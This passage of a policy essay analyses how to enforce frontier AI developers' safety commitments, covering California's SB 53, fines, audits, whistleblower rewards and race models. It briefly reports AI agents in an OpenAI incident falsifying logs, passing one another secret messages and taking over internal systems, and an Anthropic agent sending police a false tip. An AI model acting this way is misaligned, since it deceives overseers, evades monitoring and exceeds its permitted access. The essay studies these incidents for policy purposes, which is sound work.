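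OpenAI's wording gives it a partial defence. Its promise to use the tiers applies only "where appropriate and practicable", and it described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also said, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the assessments they make under their frameworks, including the results, whenever they release a new frontier model. So OpenAI apparently either owed the public a summary of its review of Astra's tiers or departed from its framework by not reviewing them. This makes the allegation stronger than the earlier one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a dispute about the meaning of a single phrase.

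No official has publicly acted on the Astra allegation. The attorney general's November lawsuit centres on the July break-in. After the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Only that office can seek a fine under SB 53, so even a breach that everyone can see may go unpunished if the office has other priorities.

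### Why the summer's incidents fell outside SB 53

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
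- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

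The July break-in injured nobody, so only deception could have made it reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". KQED explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. It covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents falsified logs and left one another secret messages, which looks like deception of OpenAI that the test wasn't meant to provoke. The state could have argued this, but it would also have had to show that the conduct materially increased catastrophic risk.

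The narrow definition was deliberate. A California State Assembly analysis lists late amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, the act's author, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July incident. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks could have helped prevent such incidents.

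In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition covers the Hugging Face incident but not agents taking over the developer's own systems, which the attorney general says also happened at OpenAI. The company separately proposed stronger protection for those systems.

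None of these proposals would specifically require a developer to report that it had skipped a promised test. SB 53 comes closest by requiring a summary for each new model, which must also describe other steps the developer took to follow its framework. A developer that skipped a test would have to admit it, omit the test from the summary or lie. Legislators could prevent the omission by requiring the summary to list every test in the framework and the date the developer finished it.

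### Auditors, regulators and outside testers

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

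So far California has mostly trusted developers rather than checking on them. SB 53 doesn't require an audit or give inspectors a right to enter a laboratory, so officials depend on what developers send them and what they can subpoena. The attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued 47 days later, complaining that it still lacked details of all the incidents the company knew about.

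Outsiders will see even less, because incident reports and reports from employees are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries, but they won't name companies.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could compare a developer's framework with its test records and find a skipped test without a tip. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which assesses a policy proposal by OpenAI, warns that outside audits depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Audits could start by checking whether a developer ran a particular test, which is much easier than judging whether its models are safe.

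Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Frauds at clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's longtime auditor, came to light more often once someone else examined the books. That is an argument for requiring AI developers to change auditors every few years.

The European Commission can fine a developer for a false answer even if it never proves the underlying breach. If it asks a precise question, such as "On what date did you complete this test?", a developer that skipped the test must admit it or risk a second penalty. But the Commission has to know which question to ask, and it has published little about the requests it sent to more than 30 companies in September.

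Independent researchers can uncover a lot, but usually only from what the developer lets them examine. After the July incident, OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to records from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A court would need to know both to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

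### Protecting whistleblowers and paying them

The people most likely to know about a skipped test work for the developer. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detection, which did not depend mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC. People with access to information or a financial reward were more likely to come forward. In health care, where federal law pays people who expose fraud against the government, employees revealed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

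SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

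SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who hears about the skipped test may not qualify, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The late amendments also removed protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises these changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. The rule on dismissals strongly favours the employee, so "illusion" is too harsh, but SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

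The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including its largest award, $279 million, in 2023. The programme therefore attracts useful information, although some recipients might have come forward without a reward. It also attracts a great deal of other information, and more than half of the roughly 25,000 tips the SEC received in the 2024 fiscal year came from two people.

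Copying those percentages into SB 53 would achieve little with its current penalties. Thirty per cent of the $1 million maximum is $300,000, while the OpenAI employees who sold shares in October 2025 received millions of dollars each. But a 10% share of a $1.6 billion penalty would be $160 million, enough to compensate for a lost career at almost any developer. A legislature could pay much less. If a fixed reward of $20 million raised the chance of a report from 50% to 75%, it would lower the break-even penalty in the table by about $2 billion.

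Employees of a listed developer may already qualify for an SEC award if the company misled its investors about a test.

### Promises that a court can enforce

Someone who sees a developer skip a test will struggle to prove a breach if nobody can tell whether the developer had promised to run it. SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach to various risks but lets it choose the wording, so a general description may satisfy the law.

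OpenAI's framework includes several commitments that a court would struggle to apply. The company promises not to release a model whose remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". To prove a breach, the attorney general would have to establish what level of risk is acceptable, how risky the model was and what OpenAI believed at the time, and OpenAI could produce an expert witness on each point.

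A promise is much easier to enforce if an outsider can establish a breach from a date, a document or a number. OpenAI's promises might be rewritten like this, with invented thresholds:

| Present wording, in substance | Measurable version |
|---|---|
| OpenAI estimates risks using tiers, where appropriate and practicable. | Before any customer can use a new frontier model, OpenAI will publish its tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model without a tier counts as tier 3. |
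| OpenAI won't release a model whose risks exceed acceptable levels without further safeguards. | OpenAI won't release a model in tier 2 or above for cyber offence until an outside tester has spent 200 hours attacking its safeguards and obtained help with no more than 2 of 100 prohibited tasks. OpenAI will file the tester's signed report with the state before release. |

Under the first rewritten promise, anyone with a web browser could have settled the dispute over Astra. The second would let a court compare the date of a report with the date of a release.

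A developer could keep a measurable promise by training its model to refuse the 100 listed tasks but not similar ones, and the list will become outdated. So the tester should choose the tasks and keep them secret, and the state should be able to approve a replacement test. The broader promise is still useful, with a smaller penalty for breaking it, because it covers dangers that nobody thought to list.

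Developers have little reason to volunteer for this, so a regulator would have to require measurable wording for the most important commitments.

### Penalties that encourage concealment

Becker's argument for rare but enormous fines assumes that offenders can't influence their chances of getting caught. In 1990 the economist Arun Malik analysed what happens when they can. A heavier fine gives offenders a reason to spend more on avoiding detection, which is a waste for society, so the highest possible fine is not always the best one.

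Suppose the developer can reduce its chance of being sanctioned from 25% to 10% by spending $50 million on concealment, for instance by keeping the decision to a few well-paid people and routing it through lawyers.

| Penalty | Expected cost without concealment | Expected cost with concealment | Profit from the cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $50 million | $70 million | $350 million |
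| $1.6 billion | $400 million | $210 million | $190 million |
| $3.5 billion | $875 million | $400 million | zero |

Concealing a breach starts to pay once the penalty exceeds $333 million. The $1.6 billion penalty that seemed to remove the profit therefore gives the developer a reason to hide the breach, and leaves it $190 million ahead. Removing the profit takes a $3.5 billion penalty, or a larger one if the developer has a better method of concealment.

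When an AI developer hides a breach, the damage goes beyond the wasted $50 million, because other developers and the government lose the chance to learn from it. The easiest way to hide a dangerous result is to skip the test that would produce it, so the law should treat a missing record as a breach in itself.

Lower penalties for companies that report themselves can counter this. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a state can charge an offender who confesses slightly less than the expected cost of staying silent. The offender then prefers to confess, and deterrence hardly changes. If the full penalty for the skipped test is $3.6 billion, the developer's expected cost of concealing it is $410 million. Reducing the penalty to $405 million if the developer reports itself would make confessing cheaper than concealment, and the developer would still lose $5 million by skipping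 the test.

The reduced penalty has to exceed the gain. If the state charged only $100 million, the developer could skip the test, report itself the next day and keep $300 million. The full penalty also has to stay high so that companies have a reason to report themselves. A regulator won't know these amounts to within a few million dollars, so a simpler rule would be to charge self-reporting companies their gain plus a small margin, and to apply the multiplier only to companies that don't report themselves.

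The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy. A company that discovers a violation through its own checks and reports it within 21 days can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it meets certain other conditions, though the agency can still take whatever the company gained. This suits breaches that managers never intended and discover only later, when the temptation is to say nothing.

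SB 53 does not reduce penalties for developers that report their own incidents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, and California sued it within four months, partly over what the disclosure left out. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents soon afterwards. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or it may have decided that staying silent is safer.

A lower penalty for companies that report their own breaches would work better alongside rewards for whistleblowers. If any of fifty employees could collect $20 million by reporting a skipped test, and the company could get the lower penalty only by reporting first, its managers would have good reason to report quickly.

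## How do companies respond to penalties?

The break-even calculation counts a penalty as one more business cost, but people and companies sometimes respond to penalties in other ways. A developer that is penalized only for breaking promises can also avoid the penalty by making fewer promises.

### A fine that made parents later

The best-known penalty to backfire was a fine for late parents at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they didn't. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals at ten centres for four weeks in 1998, then introduced a fine at six chosen at random. Parents who came ten or more minutes late paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels.

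Late arrivals at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week to 16 while the fine was in force. At the other four, they fell from 10 to 9. After the fine ended in week 17, the six centres averaged almost 19 late arrivals a week for the rest of the study.

The contract with parents had not specified what would happen if they were late. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their child's place. Once they learned that lateness cost only 10 shekels, they came late more often, and cancelling the fine did not restore their fear.

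Gneezy and Rustichini's daycare study doesn't show that fines in general backfire. They accept that a very large fine might have made every parent arrive on time. A French city later reduced late pickups with a fine that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude the child as a last resort.

The closest parallel in AI is the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53. The 10-shekel fine was about 40 times larger as a share of the monthly day-care fee than $1 million is as a share of Anthropic's monthly revenue. Managers who had vaguely feared ruin if they broke their safety framework might find the $1 million limit reassuring. But it applies only to fines under SB 53, and California's suit against OpenAI under older laws shows that a developer can face much larger claims.

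### What has worked on companies

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. It sorted the measures into laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. Mixtures deterred consistently. 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public policy, has low confidence in the review, so the review is weak evidence that punishment fails on its own.

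Florida provides a stronger test. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the state's penalties for serious air pollution violations were too low, and Florida raised them sharply. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) compared Florida's plants with plants in nearby states before and after the change. Emissions of harmful pollutants fell by roughly 31%, and compliance rose by 0.15% to 43.1%, depending on the group of plants.

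Plants without serious violations improved too, although their penalties had hardly changed. Plants classed as serious violators face more inspections and higher fines until they fix every outstanding problem, so other plants had a reason to avoid that classification. Serious violators paid an average of only about $5,900 per inspection nationwide, so a modest fine can be effective if it also leads to closer supervision. New York's law raises the maximum penalty for later violations but does not bring more inspections.

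American pollution fines may still be too low, despite the Florida result. *Profiting from Pollution* examined hundreds of emissions violations over several decades and concluded that the EPA does not punish them effectively, even though its policy is to take away at least the economic benefit of a violation.

Publicity can greatly improve compliance. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose violations passed a threshold. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson used that threshold to isolate the effect of the releases and found that one release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Employers seem to have feared how their workers would react. AI developers may have the same fear, because AI researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs. California's yearly summaries of AI incidents won't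 create this pressure because they won't name companies.

How a fine is calculated matters as well as its size. Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren (2025), in *How the design of cartel fines affects prices*, had people play sellers who could secretly agree on prices. The average fine a cartel could expect was the same in every version of the experiment, but the formula for calculating it differed. Prices were lowest when the fine depended on how much the cartel had overcharged, and highest when it depended on revenue. Cartels were about equally common under every formula.

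A fine based on what a developer gained might limit how far developers go in breaking a safety commitment without changing how many break one. A fine of 3% of turnover, by contrast, is the same whether skipping a test gained the developer $40 million or $4 billion.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is the closest model for large fines on technology companies, but its effects are hard to isolate. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) counted trackers on websites before and after the law took effect in May 2018. The average rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on websites subject to the GDPR and from 9.3 to 19.4 on other websites. If both averages would otherwise have grown by the same amount, the law prevented about four trackers per site. That is a big assumption for groups that started so far apart, and the estimate covers the whole law, not only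 its fines.

Many of those fines remain unpaid. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* reports that Ireland's regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in fines on large technology companies, which had paid €20 million, or 0.5%.

### When silence beats a promise

Suppose the developer in the example hasn't yet promised the safety test. Promising it would bring in $100 million of profit from customers who want a tested model, while skipping the test would still gain $400 million. The law punishes only broken promises, with a fine of $2 billion and a 25% sanction probability, so a breach costs $500 million on average. The developer could instead make a vague promise, which would attract only $80 million of business, but the chance of a court finding a breach would be 3%.

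| Developer's choice | Expected profit without the fine | Expected profit with the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Promise the test and run it | $100 million | $100 million |
| Promise the test and skip it | $500 million | zero |
| Promise something vague and skip the test | $480 million | $420 million |
| Promise nothing and skip the test | $400 million | $400 million |

Without the fine, the developer does best by making a clear promise and breaking it. The fine makes a vague promise its best option, followed by silence. This prevents a broken promise, but the developer still skips the test.

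Making a clear promise and keeping it is better for a developer than saying nothing only if the promise is worth more than it costs to keep. That cost depends on the competition. If the developer is far ahead, it might see only a 10% chance that a delay will cost it $400 million, and otherwise expect the delay to cost nothing. Keeping the promise would then cost $40 million on average, less than the $100 million it brings in. Developers will therefore be most willing to make promises when they don't expect to be constrained much by them. Anthropic's rewritten policy fits this pattern, since it provides for delay when the company has a clear lead but not in a tight race.

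The developer does even better if it can withdraw without penalty, because it can earn the $100 million while it is ahead and drop the promise if a rival catches up.

Vague promises were common before anyone proposed to fine companies for breaking them. The White House pledge on rewards for finding flaws was for companies to include "AI systems" in their existing programmes. To score companies on it, Wang and colleagues had to add a condition that the programme cover the company's main model or system. A court deciding on a $2 billion fine would be much less willing to add a missing condition.

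### Making promises worth keeping

The most direct remedy is a legal minimum that requires every large developer to run the test. A developer that skips it then faces the same $2 billion fine whether or not it made a promise. A developer that stays silent and skips the test now loses $100 million on average, while one that promises the test and runs it still earns $100 million.

Developers might welcome a binding minimum safety requirement. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Each would invest more in safety if it were sure the other would too, but neither can make that commitment on its own. A rule requiring slightly more from both makes both better off, though the paper also shows that badly chosen rules can backfire. In the model, both companies do only what the rule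 requires, so a minimum doesn't replace commitments that go further.

A notice period can discourage a developer from withdrawing a safety promise to release a model sooner. In the example, the promised test would delay the release from 1 March to 1 May. If the developer had to keep its promise for three months after announcing a withdrawal, and announced it on 1 March, it could not release the untested model until 1 June, a month later than if it had run the test. California's rule is much weaker, because a developer can publish a change to its promise up to 30 days after making the change.

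A developer could still give notice long before it needed to. The law could prevent this by requiring the finished model to meet the promises in force when its training began, unless a regulator agrees to an exception. Developers might respond by promising less from the start, so a notice period works best alongside a legal minimum.

Governments can also reserve benefits for developers that make binding commitments, such as public contracts or lighter penalties for honest mistakes. In the example, the promise is already worth $100 million in sales, so the benefit must exceed $300 million for the developer to do better by making the promise than by making none.

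| Rule | Stay silent and skip the test | Promise the test and run it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for broken promises only | $400 million | $100 million |
| Same fine for every developer that skips the test | loss of $100 million | $100 million |
| Fine for broken promises, plus a $350 million benefit for promising | $400 million | $450 million |

Benefits are expensive because they also go to developers that would have run the test anyway. They make more sense for ambitious commitments that lawmakers aren't ready to require.

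### Sanctions in a race

The example so far has treated the behavior of the developer's rivals as fixed, but they also decide whether to take risks. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several co-authors have built a series of models in which developers influence one another.

*To regulate or not* (2019) introduced the basic version, in which two developers race towards a large prize. In each round, each developer chooses to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than one. Each round also brings a little income from the market, which the developers share according to speed. The first to finish takes the prize, and if they tie, they split it. But if a developer wins by working unsafely, there is a probability *p* that a disaster wipes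 out everything it earned.

When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, the results depend almost entirely on *s* and *p*. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but keep the prize only with probability 1 − *p*. Working safely is better for the pair if

p > 1 − 1/s

An unsafe developer also beats any safe one it meets, so safe work is harder to sustain than this suggests. Han and co-authors assume that developers copy whatever has been most profitable for others. Safe work then spreads only if

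p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Chance that an unsafe winner loses everything | Better for the two developers together | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Penalties are needed only in the middle row. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but who lose some speed themselves. In the middle range, this generally reduces unsafe work. Below 33%, a punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little does harm, because it stops fast work that would have left the developers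 better off. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem but are usually less effective, so Han and colleagues favour rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

The 33% threshold is too generous to developers because, in this model, the unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster but the public is unharmed. If a disaster also did the public damage worth nine times the prize, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%. The concern about overregulation therefore applies to much less AI development than the table suggests.

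The 2020 paper also reports that the results barely change if unsafe developers sometimes get caught and lose that round's income. In its standard example, the prize is 10,000 and each round's market is worth 4, so losing a round's income hardly matters. A fine based on current revenue is weak for the same reason when developers are competing for something much larger. Slowing the unsafe developer does work, which is an argument for suspending its model until the developer has run the test.

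### Should the law punish only those who promised?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) comes close to defending a system that punishes only broken promises. In its model of an AI race, each developer can offer beforehand to commit to safe work, and the commitment takes effect if both accept. A developer that commits and then works unsafely is punished by its rival or an outside institution. One that declines can take risks without punishment, which the paper calls "honest" unsafe behaviour.

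In the model, this produces nearly the best result at every level of risk. When risk is low, developers decline to commit and work fast. In much of the middle range, the most successful developers commit, keep their word and punish those that don't.

Staying silent doesn't win there because committed developers work safely only when their rivals have also committed. A silent developer therefore faces an unsafe rival instead of a slow one it can easily beat. In the earlier $400 million example, the rivals behaved the same whatever the developer promised, so it lost nothing by staying silent.

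A real system would need commitments between developers that everyone can check, and competition law may restrict such agreements. In the model, developers that promise and cheat also reappear when punishment costs too much and achieves too little. Since the 2021 model again leaves out harm to the public, it provides no grounds for letting a developer decline a test that protects other people.

### What newer studies add

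In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved players forward one and a half steps instead of one but raised their risk of a setback if they won, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often participants chose unsafe development.

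The opponent's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe choice. Players who were ahead tended to take fewer risks, though the evidence for this is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and volunteers in a game may behave differently from company boards. Still, the results suggest that beyond some point a larger penalty deters less than evidence that rivals are behaving safely.

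Other extensions use language models to play the developers. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) adds users and regulators who have their own reasons to neglect their duties. When users trusted developers only if regulators were effective, both developers and regulators tended to behave worse. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race to more than two companies and finds that leading language models choose more extreme strategies than people do. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of how companies would respond to a fine.

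Developers may also slow down without a penalty. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when profit-seeking firms would do this. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

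Suppose two firms' profits grow 10% a year when both race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow only 5% a year, so both do better by racing unless it adds more than about a 5% yearly chance of disaster. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, restraint is the only stable outcome. The size of the danger matters here, unlike in Tan's deposit model, because the firms can respond to each other.

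Restraint is harder when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. A duty to disclose the capabilities of unreleased models could therefore slow a race even if nobody paid a fine. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that races aren't inevitable where institutions favour cooperation, for example through shared safety tests.

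### Rivals beyond the enforcer's reach

In Han's basic model, punishing only one of two developers can leave the danger unchanged. If the punished developer switches to safe work, its unpunished rival wins the race and faces the same chance of disaster. Developers often make this argument against unilateral rules, and it is correct when the rival is close behind. But a developer with a six-month lead can run a two-month test and still be four months ahead.

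Regulators of a large market can influence foreign companies that want to sell there. The EU's fines apply to any developer that offers its models in the EU, and experience with the GDPR is encouraging. Foreign companies serving European customers sometimes complied more fully than European ones. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites aimed at audiences outside Europe reduced their connections to third-party technology providers.

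Penalties work only on companies that want access to the market. Fines can't do much about a foreign developer that gives its model away for anyone to download, because it has no local sales to lose. To restrain such a rival, a government would need trade restrictions or an international agreement. It could also let its own developers seek an exemption when an untested foreign rival is about to overtake them. A regulator should decide whether to grant the exemption, because a developer has an interest in believing that its rivals are close.

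### Too important to punish

A developer that regulators can penalize may become so important that they are reluctant to do so. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told the Senate that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges could damage the economy. A government whose army, hospitals and offices run on one company's models would have similar worries about punishing that company.

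If the developer in the example believes there is a 50% chance that the government will drop a case it could win, the sanction probability falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the break-even penalty doubles to $3.2 billion. A larger fine could make the problem worse by giving the government more reason to hesitate.

A penalty is easier to impose if it takes money from shareholders without interrupting the service, as a fine paid by issuing new shares would. Suspending every model would be much harder to impose than the brief withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Governments can also preserve their ability to impose penalties by using more than one supplier.

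### The case against punishing broken promises

Critics reasonably worry that penalties will make companies less candid. Companies also use safety frameworks to tell the public what they fear and what they hope to do. If any sentence could lead to a $2 billion fine, lawyers will remove the most informative ones. Limiting large penalties to a short list of measurable promises would leave developers free to describe their other plans. To encourage disclosure, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes reducing penalties for companies that find and report their own violations, much as the EPA does.

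Rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. Peukert and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect, the market for web technology became more concentrated and most suppliers lost market share. Garrett Johnson (2022) reviewed the wider literature in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* and found mostly harm to companies, including to innovation and competition, but also some real improvements in privacy. But the GDPR applied to businesses of every size, while California's revenue threshold exempts most small AI companies from the state's fines.

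Penalties can delay useful products too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines increase spending on safety without costing the government extra money, but reduce the profits from using AI and so may slow its adoption. The model assumes perfect enforcement. In practice, mistaken penalties would slow adoption further, and undetected breaches would reduce the safety benefit.

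Some people would rather make developers pay for harm than for broken promises. Kahn (2026) explains in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability makes a company responsible for harm it causes, even if it was not negligent and meant no harm. In many places, for example, tiger owners are strictly liable for injuries their tigers cause. Under strict liability, a developer gains nothing by avoiding promises, and courts don't have to decide what a vague promise meant. Developers also have a reason to take precautions that no regulator or framework listed.

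Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage developers from releasing models openly, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A more basic problem is that developers pay nothing under strict liability until somebody suffers harm. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither act did much damage, so strict liability would have cost Anthropic very little, even though such incidents are useful warnings.

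For larger risks, strict liability makes the developer run the test only if the expected harm from skipping it exceeds the $400 million gain, which supporters can reasonably call the right outcome. But this works only if the developer can judge the risk without running the test and can still pay after a catastrophe. A penalty for skipping a required test avoids both problems, and a country could combine it with strict liability for any resulting harm.
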